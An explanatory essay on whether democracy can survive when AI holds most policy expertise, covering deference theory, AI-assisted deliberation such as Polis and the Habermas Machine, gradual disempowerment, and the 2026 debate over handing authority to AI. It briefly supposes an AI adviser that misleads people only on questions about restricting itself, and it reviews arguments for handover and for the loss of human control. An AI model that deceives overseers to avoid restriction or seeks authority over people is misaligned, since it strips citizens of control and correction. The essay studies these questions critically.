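# Can democratic self-government survive when nearly all decision-relevant expertise lies with AIs?

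## What self-government requires of citizens who rely on experts

In a democratic system of self-government, citizens set the aims of public policy as equals and can contest, change and revoke the decisions made for them. They don't have to understand every decision, and the citizens of large countries never have. For example, a central bank's economists forecast inflation with mathematical models, and its governors set interest rates partly on the basis of those forecasts. The rates affect mortgages, wages and jobs across the country, but hardly any voters could check the models, and most members of parliament couldn't either. Philosophers call it epistemic deference when people accept a claim, such as the bank's forecast, because a better-informed source makes it, without being able to check the reasons themselves.

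Few people think a country stops being a democracy when it delegates power to a central bank. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that such delegation works because the legislature or the electorate can watch the body it has empowered, judge its performance and take the power back.

If almost all the knowledge relevant to public decisions lay with AI systems, whether people still governed themselves would depend on what had made their reliance on human experts acceptable. The political scientist Robert Dahl's classic *On Democracy* (1998) offers limited help with that question. Dahl called political equals' reliance on experts a serious problem that democrats would be foolish to ignore, but then said he would have to ignore it.

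### Aims, means and a chain of partial understanding

The usual starting point is the philosopher Thomas Christiano's account in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). Citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose their society's aims and everyone else in the division of labour faithfully pursues them. The aims have to be reasonably definite, since an instruction like "improve the economy" would leave nearly everything to the economists. Citizens also have to settle the trade-offs, such as how much unemployment they would accept for how much less inflation. Choosing aims and settling trade-offs has to be a small enough task to fit around work and family.

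Christiano leaves the aims to citizens because people disagree deeply about which values matter and in what order, and no public standard exists for identifying moral experts. He doesn't claim that everyone is equally wise about values, and some people may well know better. But any official ranking of moral expertise would look, to those near the bottom, like a decision that their interests count for less.

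Leaving the means to experts raises the worry that they will pursue aims of their own. Snježana Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out the four mechanisms on which Christiano relies. The most important here is overlapping understanding. Nobody understands every step between the research paper and the ballot, but people at neighbouring steps understand much of each other's work, enough to catch nonsense from one step up. An academic economist can follow the bank's model. A finance ministry official with some economics can follow the academic, a specialist journalist or a party's policy adviser can follow the official, a politician can follow the adviser, and voters can follow the politician well enough to notice when the politician's account stops making sense.

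The other mechanisms depend on this one. Rival parties keep their own experts, who look for evidence the other side missed (competition). Experts who prove incompetent or unfaithful lose trust, influence and sometimes their posts (sanctions). And some experts share the background and outlook of the citizens they serve, which gives them a motive to serve them well (solidarity).

Prijić-Samaržija objected that all four mechanisms could work perfectly without any citizen knowing it. Decisions would be good, but citizens would still be trusting blindly. She argued that citizens need evidence that the process deserves their reliance, even if they can't assess the experts' reasons, and that the mechanisms can supply this evidence. Christiano had resisted the idea because he thought it would require citizens to know some of what the experts know, but she persuaded him on both points. When the science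 behind a party's policy falls well below the standards of the relevant research community, the party's rivals have a strong incentive to publicize it. "Alarm bells go off", and citizens can notice them even if they don't understand the science.

AI makes it harder to separate aims from means, and the two were never cleanly separate. Dahl pointed out that people who agree on an end still disagree over which means are desirable or acceptable. Suppose voters want lower inflation without needless unemployment. Lowering it quickly eliminates jobs now, while lowering it slowly erodes savings for longer, so the "best" route depends on whose losses matter more. Human economists make such judgements all the time, often without noticing, and other economists with different politics then read the work and object. If an AI system produces the plan and no human specialist can reconstruct how, the value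 judgement stays hidden in what looks like technical advice.

The chain also needs a first link, someone who can assess the model's output. If the academic economist can't follow the model, the official has no one to rely on, and journalists, politicians and voters would go on discussing an output that none of them could assess. Competition fades if every party consults the same system. Sanctions change too, because an AI system has no career to lose as an economist does, although its developer has a business. Other AI systems might raise some of the alarms, provided people have methods for telling true alarms from false ones. But Dahl's list of the institutions that a large democracy needs includes sources of information outside the control of the government or any other single political group. An AI adviser on which everyone depended would fail that requirement if one such group controlled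 it, however accurate it was.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody can understand the advice, as long as it is good. This view leads towards what Dahl, borrowing from Plato, called guardianship, which is rule by those said to know best and the oldest rival to democracy. Its defenders can accept that everyone's interests count equally. They deny only that ordinary people are competent to look after those interests, and they point out that sensible people obey doctors and pilots.

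Dahl answered that a patient who takes a doctor's advice still decides whether to have the treatment. Experts should be "on tap, not on top", especially where the state enforces the decision with prison. Governing also involves trade-offs that no science can settle, such as whether to protect a wilderness or miners' jobs. Guardians would need to be incorruptible as well as wise, and power tends to corrupt. Somebody would also have to choose the first guardians, and somebody would have to be able to dismiss bad ones. Some of these replies rest on facts about human beings. An AI system might know more than any human elite, and it has no relatives to favor. The questions about trade-offs, appointment and dismissal would remain.

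David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the underlying mistake the expert/boss fallacy. Being right about what should be done doesn't give someone the authority to rule. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to the state that rules them. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, and even that a more accurate procedure than democracy might exist. But he argues that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a test that excludes the crazy and the vicious but protects many people who are simply mistaken. On this view, even if the pope had direct access to God's will, no one would be justified in coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

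Accuracy still matters to Estlund. If fairness were all that counted, a country could replace its elections with coin flips. He thinks democratic laws bind people because democracy does better than chance and best among the procedures that pass his acceptability test. In much the same way, a jury's verdict binds a jailer who privately thinks the jury got it wrong.

Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) argues that "because I know best", where true, is a much better justification than "because there are more of us", and suggests that the acceptability test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This concern has some force, since the test depends so heavily on which views count as qualified. *Authority and Expertise* offers an objection to rule by experts that doesn't need the test. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for the subject's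 own unreliability, so it fails if adopting a policy of obedience leaves the subject with a very similar problem. This objection applies rather well to AI, because a citizen who can't judge monetary policy may be no better at judging which AI system to obey about it.

Joseph Raz's account is more favorable to expert rule. As Stephen Darwall (2011) states it in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, an authority is normally justified when people would act better on reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding. People needn't understand the authority's reasoning, though Rost notes that they must be able to assess its track record. Darwall objects that these are the wrong kind of reasons, because good grounds for following someone do not by themselves establish that person's authority. A blunter objection, which *The Limits of Razian Authority* takes seriously, is that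 Raz's test cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. The test would have equal trouble denying it to a sufficiently wise AI system.

Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination rules that dictator out. For Pettit, you lose your freedom when someone could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. According to Rost's summary, a state avoids dominating its citizens only where they have "equally shared control" over those in power. A central bank more or less meets this standard because an elected parliament can rewrite its mandate. An AI system that nobody could overrule would fail it even if every decision the system made were faultless, and Rost argues that a wide enough gap in capability would leave nobody able to overrule the system.

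### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing advice among them

Raz and Pettit are concerned with rulers, but an adviser gives no orders, so the citizen's first problem is what to believe. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) distinguishes two ways of taking advice from an AI system that reliably outperforms its user. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that when the system has the better track record, mixing in the user's own opinion can only lower accuracy. Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among others, though a heavy one.

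Lange's case against replacement is that AI makes the familiar dangers of deference worse. A system with an impressive record looks infallible, so users assume it has already taken their own evidence into account. It shows no hesitation that might warn them. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis gains no reasons she could use later. So Lange would have users defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they know something the system plausibly didn't consider.

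A citizen who conscientiously weighs an AI adviser's advice against her own opinion will almost always end up following it if the adviser is much more accurate than she is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the adviser is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the citizen on 60%, and that their errors are independent. The adviser is right and the citizen wrong on 38% of questions (0.95 × 0.40), and the reverse happens on 3% (0.05 × 0.60). So when they disagree, the adviser is right about 93% of the time (38 out of 41). To have good reason to reject the advice, she would need evidence on that particular question that is more reliable than the adviser's 95%.

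For one person, then, the two views hardly differ in practice, but for a group the difference matters. If 101 such citizens judge independently and vote, their majority is right about 98% of the time, which beats the adviser, because individual errors mostly cancel out (the Condorcet jury theorem). If all 101 copy the adviser instead, each sensibly raises their own accuracy from 60% to 95%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 95%, and nobody catches the adviser's errors any more.

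The advantage of three percentage points is fragile. It takes roughly 65 independent citizens just to match the adviser. Citizens who all picked up the same misconception from the same newspaper wouldn't cancel one another's errors, and if each were right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 would be right about 16% of the time. The group does better than by either voting alone or copying the adviser if the citizens judge first, without seeing the advice, and the adviser's verdict is then counted as seven extra votes, which is about what its accuracy warrants. The group is then right about 99% of the time, and it outvotes the adviser in nearly nine out of ten cases where the adviser is wrong. Weighing the advice is therefore better than deferring to it, as long as the weighing happens once, for the whole group. If each citizen weighs the advice privately, they all end up copying it,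 because it outweighs any one person's judgment.

Maintaining those independent judgements takes some effort. Lange worries about "expertise atrophy", in which specialists who always defer lose the ability to notice mistakes. Two of his four conditions, a rival authority and new evidence, are of little use to people who no longer have any knowledge of their own.

The arithmetic also assumes that the question has a right answer that everybody wants. Whether to accept more unemployment for a quicker fall in inflation has no such answer until people have settled their aims, and an accuracy score can't settle those. The arithmetic assumes honest errors too. An adviser with aims of its own could score 95% on 1,000 questions and be wrong on just the 50 that affected those aims, such as whether to restrict the adviser.

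AI already helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems, according to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). Pournaras and colleagues are among those who expect well-designed AI to strengthen self-government by helping citizens find common ground and deliberate. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* expresses the opposing fear that citizens long used to deferring will let AI decide for them. Those who share this fear want to stop the gradual shift to algocracy, in which algorithms structure or make public decisions that people cannot meaningfully understand or contest. Others expect the same shift but would accept it, and would even deliberately hand over final authority, if the AI systems proved trustworthy.

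## The case that AI can strengthen self-government

Elections give governments only a rough guide to what voters want policy to achieve. A vote for one of a handful of parties doesn't show how much unemployment the voter would accept for lower inflation. People can settle such trade-offs better if they hear evidence, listen to others who disagree and have time to change their minds. But careful deliberation has never been done on a large scale. A citizens' assembly, in which citizens chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, typically has 50 to 200 members. In a country of 50 million adults, giving everyone one turn in an assembly of 150 over a fifty-year adult life would take more than 6,600 assemblies a year. According to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, the world has held just over 1,000 assemblies and similar processes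 to date.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could remove much of this limit. At present organisers have to choose between "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many", largely because extra participants need the attention of trained staff. A language model can prompt people to reflect before they speak, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, and each extra participant needs only a little more computing. People still argue and decide for themselves. If this works, AI would help citizens spell out their aims in far more detail than any ballot allows, even as it takes over the expertise about how to achieve them.

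The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give assemblies of citizens chosen by lot a central place in government. Drawing lots brings in people whom elections filter out, and she thinks their variety of experience helps a group find better solutions. She has suggested that AI could allow a large share of the population to serve in these assemblies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes such an assembly for all of humanity, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

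### Taiwan's consultations

Taiwan is the best-known example of a government trying to listen to large numbers of citizens, and its best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source program for collecting opinions. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit new ones of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis reduces this table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, then divides the people on the map into two to five groups.

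Polis also identifies statements that are likely to win approval across groups, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls group informed consensus. Suppose 900 supporters of taxi drivers and 100 supporters of Uber take part. If 90% of the taxi group and 10% of the Uber group accept a statement, it has 82% support overall, so an ordinary poll would rank it above a statement that 70% of each group accepts. Polis instead multiplies the groups' approval rates, so the divisive statement scores 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and the shared one 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). In *Bridging Systems* (2023), Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn propose applying the same principle to social media feeds, giving more prominence to posts that opposed groups both like.

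vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, used Polis to work through a dispute about Uber. According to Democracy Technologies, the two camps began far apart but came to support some of the same statements, such as one calling for a fair regulatory regime. They agreed that Uber and taxi firms should compete on equal terms, and the government drew on that agreement when it wrote new rules.

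Some of the agreement that Polis finds comes from its design. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and the software's code. The formula for choosing the next statement to show favors statements that people have already agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected. A bug disabled the formula between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff also recalculated the number of opinion groups from the final votes and got a different answer in 42 of 112 conversations. The shared statements may still be real common ground, since people did vote for them, but a report that a country has "two camps" on an issue partly reflects how the program calculates groups.

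Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, often describes a later consultation that led to a law within four months. Scammers were flooding social media with adverts in which faked celebrities recommended investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, received 1,760 valid responses and selected participants to match the population by age, sex and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups.

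The event was a deliberative poll, not a Polis consultation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has helped to run these polls in many countries, and Meta has used them too, for instance to consult people on rules about bullying in virtual reality. At this event, Stanford's platform automatically shared out speaking time and prompted quieter members to speak. Afterwards, 85.5% of participants wanted substantial fines for large platforms whose misuse of AI damages the reliability of information, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

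In April the ministry consulted the big platforms. The cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May, and the legislature passed the main one on 12 July, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The act bans large advertising platforms from carrying fraudulent adverts. They must also remove such an advert within 24 hours of an official notice, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. In 2025 the government fined Meta NT$16 million (about US$530,000) under the act, mostly for failing to disclose who had paid for adverts.

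Detected impersonation adverts fell from a peak of 38,139 a week in 2024 to an average of about 670 a week in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). Fraud as a whole fell much less, from about 19,000 reported cases a month in 2024 to 15,000 in July 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). By September 2026 the ministry was warning that fraudsters were using AI to mass-produce content and rotating their accounts to evade detection.

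Tang says of the assembly that "this sign of public will convinced the parliament", but the assembly probably had less influence than that. Two weeks before it met, Tang had told legislators about plans to regulate large advertising platforms through a different act, the Taipei Times reported. About 90% of participants supported the fines before deliberating, and support fell by 4.4 points afterwards. Fraudulent adverts weren't one of the four discussion topics, which were about platforms, AI and false information in general. In its own report, the ministry says only that the public's feedback aligned with the cabinet's draft.

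Deliberation did change some minds. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from about 83% to 56%, which suggests that people discovered drawbacks they hadn't thought of. The assembly also gave politicians evidence that strict rules would remain popular after people had heard the arguments against them, which is useful when the platforms object. But AI played only a small part, mostly keeping time.

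### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find common ground in statements that somebody has already written. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new ones. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine is the best-studied example of AI mediation, in which an AI system drafts statements that a group of people with different views can endorse. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

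1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading candidates.
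5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The members rank those too, then choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK across several experiments. For the comparison with human mediators, they used 439 participants in 75 groups. One member of each group received some training, acted as mediator, and earned a bonus for each statement that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and we can infer little from it about how the machine would compare with a professional.

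The results on division matter more. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, showed no change. Human mediators seemed to bring people together about as well in the rounds where their statements won, so the effect may come from mediation itself rather than from AI. This hardly weakens the case for AI mediation, because no country could find a human mediator for every five citizens.

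The machine gave minority opinions a weight of 29% in its first drafts, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in its revised drafts, even though it could have won approval by simply siding with the majority. People's own views still shifted towards the majority's position somewhat more often than towards the minority's.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to match the UK population and found a similar rise in agreement. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. But these participants heard no expert testimony, which a normal citizens' assembly would provide, and the machine doesn't check facts, so five misinformed people can end up with a well-written statement based on false information.

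Other uses of AI may improve the quality of discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants think an issue through with a chatbot before they joined a small group. The chatbot structured their reflection without steering them towards a view. Among 1,173 Americans in 391 groups, those who had used it deliberated better than those who had reflected alone or not at all. The improvement was fairly small (about 0.3 standard deviations) and largest in groups that disagreed. However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Fewer of those people would take part in a national system that used AI this way, and they may well have distinctive views about how much to rely on AI.

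Groups of five are also far smaller than a public of millions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. Participants' opinions averaged 65 words, so five people write about 325 words and get back a statement of about 126, or 25 words per person. A thousand people would write 65,000 words, and a statement of the same length would have about an eighth of a word for each of them. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that such summaries are never neutral, because compression always determines what remains visible. It calls for people to be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and contest it.

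The scarcest resource may be people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI makes the mediator faster, participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would scale, but it gives up the part of the original argument in which citizens themselves deliberate, and Enríquez and colleagues insist that AI should add to active citizenship rather than replace it.

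### Who has to listen

AI companies have tried these methods on their own products. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 US adults which principles a language model should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. That same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes one of the resulting methods, which scored each participant's suggestion by its approval in the group that liked it least. GPT-4 then turned the highest-scoring suggestions into policy clauses. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025), Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the teams and concluded that the programme rested on shared assumptions that its participants rarely voiced. They would like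 other kinds of participation, perhaps starting outside the tech industry.

Neither company had to follow the views of the public it consulted, and critics complain that consultations in general aren't binding. Even vTaiwan now runs on volunteers without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. One reply is that 447 people shouldn't be able to bind a country that never elected them. Taiwan's fraud act became law because elected legislators passed it, and if legislators ignore an assembly that voters respect, voters can remove them. This reply is much weaker for a company, because its users can't vote out the board.

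Giving AI-assisted consultations more power raises a different problem. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think language models should stay "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They argue that taking part in a collective decision has value in itself, which people lose when software takes their part, and that a society with deep disagreements and unequal power needs procedures whose fairness people can see. Anyone can understand how a recount checks the result of a vote, but there's no comparable way to check a language model's summary. Lazar and Manuali would still use language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

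Enríquez and colleagues accept that boundary. Participants in the Habermas Machine always vote on the statement themselves, which a defender could cite in its favor. But the system first selects the candidate statements by predicting what participants will like, and whoever draws up the options has a good deal of power over the outcome. That power wouldn't matter much if the group were only advising a parliament, but it would matter a lot if the statement became law.

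Some critics doubt that consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object more fundamentally to engineered consensus. They see democracy as a lasting contest between organised groups, such as parties and social movements, in which the losers keep taking part because they expect another chance to win. Five strangers who agree for an hour and then go home aren't bound by their agreement. Farrell and Han contrast this with the US algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donor families argued over it for a decade and reached a compromise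 that most of them could accept, partly because they had to keep dealing with one another. This is a good reason not to replace parties with AI mediation but a weaker reason to keep mediation out of politics, and Farrell and Han themselves allow that occasional deliberation can supplement the contest.

AI also helps people who have no interest in listening. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2025) describes AI as increasing the power of whoever uses it. A new US programme rewards companies for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" medical treatment, but the government could have used the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster. Schneier and Sanders want governments to use AI in ways that spread power out. David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes political players and advocacy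 groups who already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

Researchers have so far tested these tools mainly on finding agreement among citizens, which is a fairly easy task because each citizen is the best judge of whether a statement expresses their own view. Citizens can't judge an AI adviser's claim that an interest rate plan will bring down inflation with few job losses in the same way. They could agree unanimously on the aim and still not know whether the plan would achieve it. Taiwan's participants could at least question human experts.

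*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) comes a little closer, because its groups had a task with a correct answer: choosing the best candidate when members knew different things. An AI facilitator that worked with the whole group was best at bringing out the relevant facts, while one that worked with members individually was better at helping them use what they knew to make the right choice. But the members could understand each fact once they heard it, whereas citizens given advice that no human can check would have no such facts to share.

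## The case that reliance on AI becomes rule by AI, and whether to accept it

An adviser can become a ruler without any change in the law. Suppose a ministry gives its benefits officers an AI system that recommends whether to pay each claim, and leaves the final decision to them. The system is usually right, so an officer who overrules it is usually wrong. If she follows bad advice, she can say that anyone would have done the same, but if she overrules good advice, the blame is hers alone. So she overrules the system less and less. After a few years she has lost the habit of assessing claims herself, and her newer colleagues never developed it. The officers are still allowed to overrule the system, but in practice it makes the decisions.

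Andrew Sorota, a researcher on AI and democracy, describes much of this sequence in Noema. An algorithm's recommendation "becomes the default, then the rule", and officials rarely override it, partly because their institution discourages them and partly because they have forgotten how. His main example is the Dutch government's automated system for tracking welfare benefits, which led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families. This is mixed evidence for the argument: the system did great harm with little human intervention, but it wasn't better than the officials it replaced. Dutch citizens could also still find out what had happened and hold ministers accountable, and the scandal helped to bring down the government in 2021.

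The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that such a system would be objectionable even if its decisions were good. Danaher argues that the public can accept a decision as legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the process behind it, and that reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He modelled the argument on Estlund's point that being right doesn't entitle anyone to rule. He considered resisting the algorithms and accommodating them, and thought neither was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

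The historian Yuval Noah Harari extends the worry from single decisions to whole systems. In *Nexus* (2024), he recalls that hardly anyone understood the financial products behind the 2008 crisis, and asks what would happen to democracy if AI invented financial products that only AI could understand. Voters could still dismiss the finance minister, but the replacement wouldn't understand the products any better.

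Some steps in this argument have better support than others. In most areas of policy, the claim that AI advice is usually better is still an assumption about the future. The claim about blame is an inference from officials' incentives, but those incentives could have the opposite effect, since voters may well punish a minister who makes an unpopular decision on an AI system's advice. Loss of skill is easier to believe, because people generally get worse at things they stop doing. The conclusion that authority has moved rests on a philosophical judgement that a power to overrule means little if nobody is competent to use it. It also requires the loss of skill to be nearly universal, since an opposition party or a court with its own capable staff could preserve a meaningful power to overrule.

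### When the state no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. They think institutions serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't function without people. In the US, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as both workers and customers.

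Governments also rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. They need a good deal of consent, because officials can stall and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. It might still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring voters.

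Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human oversight falls behind one that doesn't, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying against any law that would slow them down. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so human expertise may shrink before AI has replaced it. People could lose control this way while getting richer, which would make the loss easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy, and distinguish it from losing the means to live.

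The history doesn't fit this account perfectly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. A defender can reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that nobody has ever seen a state that doesn't. That reply is fair, but it also makes the central claim an extrapolation.

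This loss of bargaining power is different from the loss of knowledge. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call it the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, in which rulers who live off oil have little reason to invest in their people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that elites historically extended the vote largely because they feared revolution. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, warn that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation would-be dictators have always needed. None of these arguments depends on how well citizens understand policy, so a well-informed public could lose its leverage, and a badly informed one could keep it as long as the state ran on its taxes. The remedies differ too, since giving every citizen shares in AI companies might restore some leverage but wouldn't help anyone check an inflation forecast.

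Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability would disable many safeguards at once. A central bank answers to parliament, the courts and the press, and if one misses a mistake, another may catch it. But all three depend on people who can understand what they are overseeing. Suppose each check misses 10% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same errors because no human can understand those errors, one in ten does.

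Rost tested an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements for good governance, and found structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these by keeping the authority within its remit and making the arrangement robust under stress. The other two failures are that citizens couldn't follow the reasons for decisions and would live permanently under a power they couldn't effectively contest. Rost thinks these need new political theory. Even the limited remit would be hard to maintain, because if an AI system does everything better than any human institution, any argument for giving it one job also supports giving it more. Rost's conclusions depend on an extreme gap in ability between AI and humans, and they would weaken if people could use other AI systems to close part of it.

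### Handing over on purpose

Some people draw the opposite lesson and favour a handover, the deliberate transfer of final authority over society to AI systems judged trustworthy. In October 2026, the writer Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*. He regards the state as a service provider that people may automate if AI does the job better. According to Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), Alexander describes several forms of handover and seems to prefer the most complete, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values, he would let it choose both its own direction and humanity's.

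There are good reasons to accept rule by AI. Bad government kills people through war, famine and neglect, and the principle that humans should rule is little comfort to the victims. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive far less once the cars are clearly safer. The argument that reliance on AI advice becomes rule by AI can also support a handover, although its proponents mean it as a warning. If authority is going to drift to AI systems anyway, a planned transfer to a carefully tested system may be safer than an unplanned one to whichever systems win in the market.

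The comparison with cars supports less than Alexander wants, though. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. An AI system that ran hospitals very well would be a service in the same sense, but one that arranged the world by its own judgment would also choose the aims. Schmidt and Sorota object in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country* that algorithms can't decide between competing values. Algorithms can, since a model will rank jobs above wilderness if asked. It is harder to explain why people who rank them differently should have to accept the result.

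Ruxandra Teslo asks how most of humanity would consent, and how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. A defender might propose a referendum, which would bind people who voted against it or weren't yet born. Ordinary laws do this too, but those people can campaign for repeal. If later majorities couldn't take power back from the AI, the referendum would be citizens' last act of self-government. If they could, and knew enough to tell when they should, citizens would have delegated power much as they do to a central bank, and would keep final authority.

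Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, dislikes handover, but in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he finds every alternative either worse or too unstable to last, unless nobody builds superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, would use AI to monitor other AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who says that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations that hand more over to AI keep winning.

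In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would address the gap that worries Rost, but they would have to bind OpenAI's competitors too, including those in other countries. Mowshowitz's challenge is therefore strong, but it is a claim about what people can coordinate to do and doesn't make handover legitimate.

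Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputes that rule by AI is inevitable. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a version of a lecture he gave at Harvard, argues that people in the AI industry largely accept a future in which AI runs companies and governments because it seems inevitable, whether or not they like it. His main evidence against this view is that past predictions went wrong, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Someone who thought this future was inevitable five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would probably have expected far more joblessness than there is.

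That is a reason to distrust confident timetables. It is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because employment can stay steady for years while authority over particular decisions shifts to AIs. Ball concedes he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, many of liberalism's basic principles may have to be abandoned.

### The dispute of November 2026

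Handover became a public controversy on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also cited an old company slide that had emerged in litigation and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson said that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

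Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei had told the New York Times that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had told CBS that defending democracy might eventually require fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deployed them first. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggests one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps by standards derived from human values. But he does not seem to want AI to govern, since he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

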